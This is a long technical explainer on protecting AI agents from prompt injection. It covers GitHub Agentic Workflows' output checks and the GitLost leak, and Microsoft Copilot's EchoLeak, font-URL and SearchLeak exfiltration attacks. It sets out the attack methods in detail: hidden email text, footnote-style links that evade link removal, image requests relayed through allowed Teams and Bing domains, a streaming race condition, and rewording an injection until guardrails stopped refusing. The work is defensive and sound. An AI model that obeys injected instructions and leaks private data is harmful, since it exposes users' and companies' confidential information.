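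An email can be harmful even when it goes to the right person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant sets the recipient before it reads the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can still change what the email says. They also warn against assuming that emails within an organisation are safe. These emails keep data inside the company, but a prompt injection could still make one ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

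### Checking attachments

IANS's *Telangana Cyber Security Bureau alerts people about 'Boss Scam'* (June 2026) reported more than 300 complaints across India in nearly 20 days about a fraud that uses malicious attachments. Criminals sent executives ZIP and RAR archives disguised as compliance documents. Opening one installed malware that gave the criminals access to the victim's WhatsApp sessions, which they could use to order employees to transfer money. People ran this fraud, but if an agent forwarded such a file to a customer, the file would arrive under the shop's name.

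The simplest protection is never to let the agent supply a file. If a customer needs a returns label, the agent gives the label's ID and the software attaches the document from an approved document store. The software also has to check that the document belongs to this customer, because another customer's invoice would also pass as a valid PDF.

Some agents have to pass on files from outside, such as a supplier's photographs. The software should check each file's content, since anyone can name a program `invoice.pdf`. PDF files normally begin with the characters `%PDF`, and PNG images have their own opening bytes. The software can require the content to match the name and accept only file types on an allowlist. However, opening bytes can be misleading, because someone can build a file that one program reads as a picture and another reads as something else. For photographs, the software can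 decode the image and save a fresh copy, which omits most data that isn't part of the picture.

Office documents can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside the document. A modern Word file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, so the software can check it for macros before accepting it. HTML attachments open in a browser and can run scripts there. SVG files look like ordinary pictures to most people, but they can run scripts too, because the format describes a drawing in text that can include scripts. The shop can refuse both HTML and SVG files, or convert SVG drawings to PNG.

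The software has to unpack ordinary archives and check every file inside, including any nested archives. It needs limits on nesting depth and total unpacked size because a tiny archive can expand to fill a disk. It can't inspect a password-protected archive, so the safe choice is to refuse it.

A size limit on attachments also reduces how much data can leave. A one-megabyte file holds about eight million bits, so a shop that limits its emails to 12 bits gains very little if the agent can attach a file of its own.

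WhatsApp templates can include a document at the top of the message. Meta reviews an example file when the business submits the template, but it can learn little from that example about the documents customers will receive later.

### A phone scam in an email summary

A message can do harm without any link or attachment. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in the email summaries that Google's assistant, Gemini, writes for users. A researcher had reported it to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI products. The attacker sends an email with text hidden in white or zero-size letters. When the recipient asks for a summary, Gemini follows the hidden text and adds a false security warning with a phone number to call.

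The recipient sees the warning only in the summary, so it appears to come from Google.

Google's response included some structural protection. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google said it trains its models to resist such instructions, removes suspicious links from summaries and asks users to confirm some actions. Removing links would have left the phone number in place. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reported that Google also said nobody had yet used the trick in a real attack. Google explains on its help pages that Gemini may now warn the user, leave out malicious content or decline to summarise. These measures all depend on Gemini recognising the content as malicious.

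Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before the model reads the email, and scanning each summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Scanning for phone numbers would have flagged this attack, but it would also flag a summary that correctly repeats a dentist's or hotel's number. A narrower check could compare the summary with the visible part of the email and remove any phone number that appears only in the summary. This would have stopped the scam without affecting the dentist's number, though it wouldn't stop a scam that puts its number in the visible text.

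The shop's problem is easier because it has only one helpline. The templates can include that number, and the software can reject a personal note that contains any other phone number. This check can still make mistakes, because an eight-digit order number can look like a phone number and a model can spell out a phone number in words. If the agent fills in only the order and date slots, there is no personal note where a scammer's number could appear.

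### The cost of rigid replies

A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg, that the family needs it on Saturday, and that the same thing happened last year. None of the shop's 20 templates is likely to be a good answer. The agent needs a "none of these" option that passes the email to an employee. Without it, the agent has to choose a bad reply, much as a constrained model has to choose a wrong category when the schema leaves out the right one.

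Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in their example of a furniture retailer's chatbot. The chatbot compares each request with an approved list and blocks anything too dissimilar, including honest requests that the developers didn't foresee.

The shop can write more templates with little loss of security. Doubling the number from 20 to 40 adds one bit to the information an email can carry. WhatsApp allows a business account 250 templates, or 6,000 once the business has met its verification requirements, and a choice among 6,000 templates carries less than 13 bits. More templates take more work to write and keep accurate, and the agent may find it harder to choose correctly among many similar ones.

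How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the task. Besides the scheduling agent, Jacob and colleagues tested a shopping agent that normally read product reviews. In the protected version, a separate model reduced each review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The protected agent bought a fully suitable product 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the unprotected version, and the attacks stopped working.

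In their third agent, which repaired software, the model that read the bug report could pass on only fields such as the type of bug, the files involved and the line numbers. This restriction cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to zero, but it also cut the share of bugs the agent fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute the drop in repairs to how much a repair depends on the wording of the report. They also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked.

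The shop could use templates for refunds, delivery dates and returns labels, since these emails are closer to scheduling a meeting. A complaint about a cracked table is closer to a bug report, so the agent could draft free-form replies to complaints and everything else for an employee to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Using templates for routine emails would leave the employee more attention for the difficult ones.

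## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a complete checking pipeline

GitHub stores software projects in repositories. People report bugs in a project by opening issues, propose changes to its code in pull requests, and discuss both in comments. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue in a public repository, so an agent that reads issues takes in text from strangers, just as the shop's email agent does.

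GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside repositories. A project maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. A compiler turns the description into a workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub opened the tool to its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026.

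Suppose the shop keeps its website's code in a public repository and has an agent answer bug reports there. The agent posts its comments without an employee reading them first, so the shop depends on automatic checks much more than it does with email.

### Separating the agent from write permission

The agent runs in a job that can read the repository but can't change it. To post a comment, the agent calls a tool with the text. The tool checks that the request fits a schema and adds it to a file, but doesn't post the comment. After the agent finishes, a second job, which has permission to write, collects the file, checks the requests and carries out those that pass. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out the rules for both jobs. Version 1.21.0, from May 2026, is a working draft, and GitHub warns that later versions may be incompatible with it.

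An injection can still change what the agent asks for, but it can't make the agent leak or misuse a credential for writing to the repository, because the agent's job never holds one. The draft requires the two jobs to communicate only through files that GitHub Actions stores. Each writing job gets only the permissions its task needs, so a job that creates issues can't change pull requests.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes a firewall that restricts the agent's own web requests to an allowlist of domains. A separate program can hold the key for the AI provider, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the company designed the system on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

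GitHub runs a semantic check between the agent's job and the writing job. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a second model checks the requested actions and any proposed code for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious changes. If the check flags something or fails to run, the writing job doesn't start. A project can add its own scanners or switch the check off.

The draft specification also has a milder warning mode, in which suspicious comments carry a prominent caution and suspicious requests to merge code fail. The caution may protect readers from bad advice, but it doesn't protect private data in a comment that is already public.

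According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections don't cover workflows that give the agent write permission directly, or a project's custom jobs. By default, GitHub's compiler runs in strict mode, which refuses direct write permission. A custom job receives the agent's output and acts on it with the project's own code, so the project has to supply the checks.

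### The seven stages

The draft requires every request to go through seven stages in a fixed order.

| Stage | What the code examines | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | Fields and types | Rejects the request |
| 2. Limits | Number of requests of each type | Rejects all requests of that type |
| 3. Sanitizing | Titles, comments and other text | Removes dangerous elements, or rejects the request if it can't |
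| 4. Domains | Addresses of links and images, if the project has set a list | Redacts the address |
| 5. Destination | Any other repository the request names | Rejects the request |
| 6. References | Issues and other items the request refers to | Rejects the request |
| 7. Execution | Nothing more; the job asks GitHub to make the change | Reports an error |

A request that fails any of the first six stages never reaches the seventh. The code rejects requests with the wrong form, number or destination because it can't determine what the agent should have asked for.

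By default, the agent can post one comment and open one issue per run. If the shop raises the comment limit to three and the agent requests four, the job rejects all four. GitHub's reason is that carrying out only some could leave the repository in an inconsistent state. However, an attacker can silence the agent by getting it to request one comment too many, which blocks the legitimate ones. The limit applies to each run separately, so if every new issue starts a run, an attacker who opens 20 issues can still get 20 comments under the default limit.

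A request can name another repository only if the name exactly matches one on the project's list. The draft is inconsistent about projects that have no list. Its validation rules exclude every other repository, but its description of the setting treats an empty list as no restriction. A developer who followed that description would let the agent write to any repository that the job's credential covers.

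The sixth stage mostly handles references to things that don't exist yet. If the agent requests a new issue and a comment that mentions it, the issue has no number yet, so the agent uses a placeholder. The writing job creates the issue first and then puts the real number in the comment. If the job can't resolve a placeholder, it rejects the request.

### Sanitizing a comment

The third and fourth stages overlap, because the draft's sanitizing procedure includes the domain check. It has five steps. Suppose the shop has set an allowlist containing only github.com, and the agent writes this comment:

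```
The date parser causes the crash. See [the fix](https://github.com/example-shop/site/pull/52).
![Timing chart](https://charts.example.net/52.png)
<script>showChart()</script>
`load("https://charts.example.net/52.csv")`
```

The first step removes null bytes, which are characters with the value zero. Some programs treat a null byte as the end of the text, so a check that stopped there could miss anything after it. This comment has no null bytes, so its text stays the same.

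Next, the code extracts the domain from every Markdown link and from every address in angle brackets. If a domain isn't on the list, the code replaces the address and keeps the link's visible words. The link to the fix leads to github.com, so the text again stays the same. (Anyone can create pages on github.com, which is a common weakness of domain lists.)

The third step does the same for images. The chart's domain isn't on the list, so the comment becomes:

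```
The date parser causes the crash. See [the fix](https://github.com/example-shop/site/pull/52).
![Timing chart]([URL redacted: unauthorized domain])
<script>showChart()</script>
`load("https://charts.example.net/52.csv")`
```

A browser that displays the comment now has no outside picture to fetch. The job records the removed address in a log, where the shop's developers can see what the agent tried to include.

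The fourth step removes HTML tags that run scripts or embed other pages, along with attributes that run code when, for example, someone clicks an element. It keeps a few harmless tags, such as those for collapsible sections. The draft lists the tags and not the text between them, so that text stays:

```
The date parser causes the crash. See [the fix](https://github.com/example-shop/site/pull/52).
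![Timing chart]([URL redacted: unauthorized domain])
showChart()
`load("https://charts.example.net/52.csv")`
```

Without its tags, `showChart()` is just text. Deleting tags is risky, though, because the text on either side of a deleted tag can join to form a new one. Another rule in the draft would catch this by requiring that sanitizing a text twice give the same result as sanitizing it once. If a deletion created a new tag, the second pass would remove it and the results would differ.

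In the last step, the job must leave code samples exactly as the agent wrote them, without running them or evaluating anything in them. The comment's text therefore doesn't change, and the sample still contains an address at charts.example.net, the domain that the job removed from the image. A browser doesn't fetch an address in a code sample, but anyone can read it. If the agent had put a customer's details there, they would now be public.

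The exemption is hard to avoid on a site where people discuss code, since redacting addresses could break code samples. But it works only if the sanitizer and GitHub's renderer treat each sample as ending in the same place. If the sanitizer skipped an image as code and the renderer displayed it as an image, the browser would fetch it. The draft also requires the sanitizer to close any code block that the agent left open, which removes one possible cause of a mismatch.

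The job then adds a footer, which identifies the workflow and links to a record of the run, and posts the comment.

The domain filter worked here only because the shop had set a list. In the draft, the list is empty by default, which turns the filter off. With an empty list, the job would have removed the script tags but published the comment with the outside image still in it.

The five steps also leave out plain web addresses, which GitHub turns into links even without Markdown. An example elsewhere in the draft redacts a plain address, so GitHub evidently intends the filter to cover them. A developer who implemented only the five steps would miss them.

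A separate section of the draft lists seven sanitizing steps in a different order. Several of them deal with text that triggers actions on GitHub. A comment that begins with a slash and a command word can start another automated job, so the sanitizer puts a backslash before the slash. An @ sign followed by a username notifies that person, so the sanitizer inserts a space after the @ unless the project allows that username.

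### Limits and early errors

A comment can have at most 65,536 characters, 10 user mentions and 50 links. The character limit includes the footer, which takes up roughly 200 to 500 characters.

The tool checks these limits as soon as the agent calls it. If the agent tries to mention 15 people, it gets an error that states the limit, the number it used and how to fix the comment. The agent is still running, so it can remove some names and call the tool again. If only the writing job checked the limits, the agent would have finished before the mistake was found, and someone would have to run the whole workflow again. GitHub also requires the tool's description to state the limits, so that the agent can avoid most of these errors.

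The writing job repeats the check because the tool runs in the same environment as the agent, and a compromised agent might bypass the tool by writing to the file directly. The later check therefore provides the security, and the early one is a convenience for agents that haven't been compromised.

Redactions happen only in the writing job, after the agent has stopped. If the agent cites a useful page on a domain the shop forgot to list, the agent doesn't find out about the redaction and can't suggest another source, so the reader gets a comment with a gap in it.

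The draft gives some error codes two meanings. E006 can mean that a comment is too long or that a label doesn't exist, E007 can mean too many mentions or a failure at GitHub's end, and E008 can mean too many links or text that the job couldn't make safe. Software that reacts to the error code alone could respond to the wrong problem.

These limits are more effective against spam than against leaks. By the calculation used for the shop's refund emails, 65,536 printable characters can carry about 430,000 bits, while one of those emails can carry about 12.

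### The draft and the current documentation

GitHub's user documentation differs from the draft in several ways. The comparison below uses GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the current reference page for these settings.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Links when a project sets no list | Any domain | GitHub's own domains only |
| Replacement for a forbidden address | A note that the domain is unauthorized | "(redacted)" |
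| Permitted kinds of address | `http`, `https` and `mailto` | `https` only |
| Links per comment | 50 | 50, unless the project changes it |
| Mentions per comment | 10 | 50, unless the project changes it |
| HTML tags | Removes dangerous ones | Escapes them |

The first difference matters most, because under the documented default the outside image in the shop's comment would lose its address even if the shop had configured nothing. The documentation is probably the better guide to what the product does now.

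The higher number of allowed mentions doesn't let an attacker use the agent to notify 50 strangers. By default, the sanitizer disables a mention unless the person is a verified collaborator on the project or already involved in the issue, for example as its author.

The documentation also describes checks that the draft lacks. The comment tool rejects obvious placeholders, such as a comment containing only "test", and these attempts don't count towards the limit. A project can forbid the agent from adding certain labels, which is useful because some projects use labels to start other workflows. A label that matches both a forbidden pattern and the allowlist stays blocked.

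When an agent attaches a text file to an issue, the unprivileged side reads the file and passes on only its contents, so the writing job never opens a path the agent chose. The file must also be in one of two permitted places, and the code refuses known credential folders and links that lead elsewhere. Many of the tools Ananto and colleagues tested lacked this kind of protection.

The list of permitted domains applies both to the agent's comments and to the issue text the agent receives, which developers could miss. If the shop adds a chart service so that the agent can cite it, strangers' links to that service will also reach the agent.

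### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security showed that this pipeline could publish private data in an ordinary comment. Levi's *GitLost* reported that an outsider could extract data from an organisation's private repositories by opening an issue in one of its public repositories.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow configured to start when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and text, and post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* adds that the agent posted its reply with the standard comment tool.

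Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the README files (introductory pages) of one private and one public repository and posted their contents in a public comment.

GitHub had guardrails against this. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes how the researchers tried variations until a small change in wording got the model to comply instead of refusing.

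The agent's request passed the structural checks. It had the right fields, and the agent posted one comment, which is the default limit. A README is usually far shorter than the limit of 65,536 characters. If it had contained unapproved links, the sanitizer could have redacted them, and the workflow would still have posted the rest of the text. The comment went to the issue that had started the workflow, so the rule about other repositories didn't apply. That rule restricts where the agent writes, regardless of which repository the text came from.

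The attacker did not need an image or a link to send the data to an outside server, because the comment containing it was public. Domain filters block routes out of a private conversation, so they would not prevent this leak.

Stricter rules for the comment's form wouldn't have helped much, because a sentence's form doesn't show whether it came from a private file. Code could compare each comment with the organisation's private files and block any match, but the agent could get past this by paraphrasing or translating the text. The semantic check might have caught the leak, but its documentation describes secret leaks as exposed keys, tokens, passwords and other credentials, and a README can be confidential without containing any of these.

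The fault lay in what the agent could read. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its inputs, which came from a public one. The comment tool then let the agent publish what it had read. Levi notes that this combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is commonly called the "lethal trifecta".

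Removing any one of the three would have stopped the leak. For an agent that answers public bug reports, access to private repositories is the easiest to remove. The shop's agent needs the website's code, which is already public. If it could read nothing else, an injection could still produce a rude or misleading comment, but it could not reveal private files. Noma likewise recommended giving agents only the permissions they need and restricting what they can post in public.

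Noma presented the problem as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the configuration. The configuration gave the agent too much access, but GitHub's product also allowed one agent to read private repositories and reply to strangers in public, with no rule connecting the two permissions.

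Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. Reports differ on whether GitHub then documented it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had yet to document it. Forkast reported that GitHub updated its documentation but issued no security advisory, public statement or CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). Both reports could be accurate if GitHub updated the documentation after The Next Web's report.

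Code can control which text reaches the model and what the agent may publish once it has access to private data, even without a code fix for prompt injection itself.

### Integrity filtering

GitHub controls inputs with integrity filtering, which hides content from the agent based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes it as the counterpart of the checks on outputs. The filter sorts content into five levels without analyzing its wording.

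| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code and pull requests that the project has accepted |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

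The project sets a minimum level, and nothing below it reaches the agent. If the minimum had been "approved" in Noma's test, an outsider's issue wouldn't have reached the agent, however it was worded.

An agent that sorts bug reports has to read reports from outsiders, so GitHub Next suggests a minimum of "unapproved", which hides reports from newcomers with no history but admits those from other contributors. This would stop an attacker with a new account, but not one who had already contributed to the project. It would also hide a genuine bug report from a customer who had never used GitHub.

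Maintainers can make exceptions for individual items. They can raise an issue to "approved" by adding a label or reacting with a chosen emoji, such as a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down lowers it, overriding any approval. Nothing can restore content from a blocked user.

These exceptions reintroduce human judgement and its weaknesses. Noma's issue looked like a business request, and a busy maintainer might well have approved it without noticing the instructions. GitHub Next also acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts will count as approved.

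An agent's memory could provide a way around the filter. Some workflows save files for later runs, so an agent that reads strangers' issues could save false information for a second agent that reads only trusted content. The draft specification guards against this by keeping a separate copy of the memory for each trust level. A run can read data only from its own level and more trusted ones, so the second agent doesn't see what the first one saved.

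### Tracking private data

Integrity filtering controls what can influence the agent, but GitHub Next states that this filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories. Preventing them would require secrecy labels, which record where data came from. These labels are much like the lists of permitted readers that would keep the shop's payment records out of emails to the courier.

Each repository, comment or other resource has a set of secrecy tags, and so does the agent. Write S(agent) and S(resource) for the two sets. The rules are:

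- The agent may read a resource only if S(resource) ⊆ S(agent), meaning that the agent has every tag the resource has.
- The agent may write to a resource only if S(agent) ⊆ S(resource), meaning that the resource has every tag the agent has.

Suppose a private repository has the tag `private-repo`. The agent in Noma's test would have needed that tag to read the README. A public comment has no tags, and {`private-repo`} isn't a subset of the empty set, so the second rule would have blocked the comment. The code that applies the rule wouldn't need to examine the comment's wording, so paraphrasing the README wouldn't help the attacker.

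Like the labels on the shop's records, the rule would also block harmless messages, because it would stop every public comment from an agent with access to a private repository. If the shop wanted public replies that drew on private code, it would need an employee or some other trusted step to approve them.

GitHub hasn't enabled the rule. In March 2026, it promised controls based on whether data is public or private "in the coming months". GitHub Next reports that the system already labels and tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop the agent from publishing it.

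## Microsoft 365 Copilot: link removal and two ways it failed

In GitLost, the agent posted private text in public, so the attacker only had to read it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows its answers only to the employee who asked. An attacker who gets private data into an answer still needs a way to send it to an outside server. Microsoft has been closing such routes since 2023.

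In April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, leak other text from the page through the address of a Markdown image. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes the CSP that Microsoft introduced in response. It allowed images from only four Bing domains, which Bing Chat needed to show pictures it had created for users. Rehberger's tests then stopped working, although he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had changed anything else. Microsoft told him about the fix on 15 June, but his later post, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates it to May.

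One of the four permitted domains, www.bing.com, hosts the image search that researchers used to get data past Copilot's policy in 2026.

### Copilot's defences in 2025

Copilot answers an employee's question by retrieving relevant material from their mailbox, files and chats and giving it to a language model along with the question. The mailbox includes email from strangers, so an attacker without access to Copilot can get text to the model by emailing the employee.

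Microsoft had three main defences against this in early 2025. A classifier examined incoming text for prompt injections, which is a semantic check. Code then removed external links from Copilot's answers before the employee could click them. Finally, a CSP restricted where the browser could load images from.

Microsoft says it doesn't count on blocking every injection and tries to design its systems so that a successful one does no harm. It compares this to the protections in ordinary software that stop a memory bug from becoming an attack. As an example of a deterministic defence, it cites the one it built after Rehberger reported the image problem, and it says it took similar steps against "certain untrusted links". According to its documentation, Microsoft also removes unnecessary routes for sending data out of Copilot. Copilot can read only what the user can read, but for many employees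 that includes years of email and a large share of the company's files.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security got past all three defences with a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

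The classifier failed first because the researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). An email asking a colleague to gather information looks much the same whether or not an attacker wrote it. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

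The link remover failed because Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The usual way puts the address straight after the visible words. Another puts a label there and gives the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Copilot's remover recognised only the first form, but the renderer accepted both, so the employee got a working link to the attacker's site. Markdown images have the same two forms, and the remover missed the second form for images too, so the attacker could use an image and no longer needed the employee to click.

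The CSP stopped the browser from fetching an image directly from the attacker's server, but its list of allowed domains was much longer than Bing Chat's. The version that Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a site. The researchers searched the listed domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on request, and found two. One belonged to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The other belonged to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, and didn't require an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the private data in it. The CSP couldn't block that second request because a CSP controls only the requests a browser makes.

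Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the researchers also got it to leave out the malicious email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Aim Security reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

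### Proposed repairs

Ravia thinks the main fault was that text from outside the company could direct the model to private data inside it. The link and image faults only let that data out. Reddy and Gujral propose repairs for both kinds of fault and list the attack steps they expect each repair to stop. In the table below, a dash means the repair doesn't apply to that step.

| Repair | Outside text directs the model | Classifier misses the email | Remover misses the link | Browser fetches the image | Permitted service relays the request | Data leaves without a click |
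|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text in the prompt | Stops | Stops | – | – | – | Fails |
| Use only internal sources by default | Stops | – | Stops | – | – | Fails |
| Allow only approved output formats | Stops | Stops | Stops | Fails | – | Fails |
| Check addresses against a list | – | – | Stops | Fails | Stops | Stops |
| Strict CSP | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Signed image addresses | – | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
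| Ask a person about outside content | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | – | Stops |
| Scan outgoing data | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

With signed image addresses, the browser loads every picture through the company's own server, which rejects any address without a valid, unexpired signature. An address the model made up wouldn't have one unless the company's software automatically signs whatever the model writes.

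The table records the researchers' expectations, which they based on public accounts of EchoLeak. They ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". Some entries are doubtful. According to the table, the internal-sources rule would not prevent the leak, but elsewhere the paper says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The second statement is more convincing, because the model would never have read the attacker's email. Whether address lists and strict CSPs would work depends on what the company permits. Copilot's CSP already used an allowlist, but it failed because Teams was on the list.

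Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping outside email away from the model would make Copilot less useful. Employees in sales or customer service, for example, may mostly want to ask about those messages. The paper says that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, and that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Stripping these may remove the address an attacker wants Copilot to copy, but the paper warns that attackers can encode instructions in other ways. Microsoft therefore still needs to check Copilot's output.

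Microsoft has since added another semantic check on incoming mail. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a feature, in public preview in July 2026, that quarantines emails containing prompt injections before they reach the mailbox. Like the 2025 classifier, the feature has difficulty with injections that read like ordinary requests.

### Restoring some of the links

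While Microsoft was fixing EchoLeak, it was also making link removal less strict. In *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*, Gandhi (2025) announced that Copilot Chat would no longer redact a link if it appeared in the grounding data, the material Copilot had retrieved for the answer. Neowin presented this as an improvement for users, who could now follow the links to learn more. Microsoft also began checking links when users clicked them, even for customers who didn't pay for its Defender security service.

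The new rule can still stop a link from carrying stolen data. An attacker doesn't know the data in advance, so an address containing it won't appear in the attacker's email or anywhere else in the retrieved material. This works only if Copilot compares the whole address, and Gandhi doesn't say whether it does. If it compares only the domain, an attacker can get a domain approved by mentioning it in the email.

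Even with an exact comparison, a link to a fraudulent site passes if the email already contained it. The employee then relies on the check made when they click the link, and that check may not recognise a new malicious site. It also doesn't cover images, which load without a click.

### A preview that removed images but loaded fonts

In October 2025, Rehberger reported another case in which Microsoft's code missed a way to make the browser send a request. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a new Copilot feature that displayed a preview of HTML the model had written. The preview removed image elements, but it left in background pictures and fonts named in a style sheet (the part of a page that controls its appearance), and browsers fetch those as well.

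The CSP still limited where background images could come from, but its rule for fonts was looser, so Rehberger was able to send the contents of an email to his own server in a font URL. The preview was closed by default, so the user should have had to open it, but an injection could get Copilot to do so.

The policy also differed between the sites and programs that contained Copilot. Some entries included what looked like employees' usernames, and Rehberger suspected that individual employees had added their own domains. He concluded that a CSP wasn't a reliable security boundary for Copilot. An assistant that relies on one page's policy can lose that protection when a company puts it on another page.

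Microsoft finished fixing the data leak on 5 March 2026. It had used a denylist to remove image elements but hadn't thought of fonts. An allowlist of harmless elements would have excluded style sheets without anyone having to know all the requests they can cause.

### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search in which the check would have worked if it had run sooner. The employee had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt and acted on at once. The attacker therefore didn't need to plant anything in the mailbox, and a filter that looks for suspicious domains would probably have let the link through. Varonis had earlier used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026.

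The instructions in the link made Copilot search the employee's email and write an HTML image whose address included what it found. In Varonis's demonstration, the address included an email's subject line, which can contain a still-valid login code.

To guard against dangerous HTML, Microsoft's code placed Copilot's finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would show any HTML as text. But Copilot streams its answers, so the browser displays each piece while the model is still writing the rest. The browser therefore requested the image before the answer was finished, and the data had already gone when Microsoft's code turned the answer into text.

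Varonis calls this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The check was unlikely to act first, because it couldn't start until the answer was complete.

The CSP would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image service fetches a picture from a given address to analyse it. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server requested the attacker's address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the Teams route would have left this one open.

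Microsoft published its advisory for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the moderate score to the attack needing a click. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with no action needed from customers. The Next Web also reports that Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use.

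Microsoft didn't explain in the advisory what it had changed. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses: the query that acted as a prompt, the late check and the Bing relay. Fixing any one of them would have stopped it but left the other two available for a different attack. Varonis advises companies to sanitize output as it is displayed, and to treat every permitted domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for leaking data.

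### Check the form that the renderer will display

In EchoLeak, the link remover and Copilot's renderer followed different rules about what counts as a link. Microsoft could have extended the remover to cover footnote-style links, but Ravia found several variants of that style, and the remover would have had to cover them all. A more reliable method is to convert the text once and check the result.

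Suppose the shop's software receives a draft in Markdown. A converter turns the draft into a tree, a structured record of the elements in the text. The tree stores each link's visible words and destination, and each image's source. It stores a link the same way whether the model wrote the address beside the words or at the bottom of the draft. The software compares every destination and source with the shop's list, deletes those that aren't on it, and produces the HTML for the review screen from the same tree.

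If the software turns the checked tree back into Markdown and the review screen converts it again with a different program, the two programs may interpret it differently, and the original problem returns. Markdown also allows raw HTML, which many converters copy through without recording the links and images inside. The shop can escape the HTML or use a second converter that parses it.

The software should also permit only certain kinds of element, such as paragraphs, emphasis, lists and links. The font leak happened because the code checked only one kind of element, while the browser made requests for others. Reddy and Gujral also recommend limiting output to a safe subset of Markdown.

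Checking the tree would have caught EchoLeak's link to the attacker's own site, but perhaps not the image that went through Teams. Copilot's remover did not remove internal links, and if it counted a Teams address as internal, it would have allowed the image however the model wrote it. Removing all images would have stopped the attack in either case.

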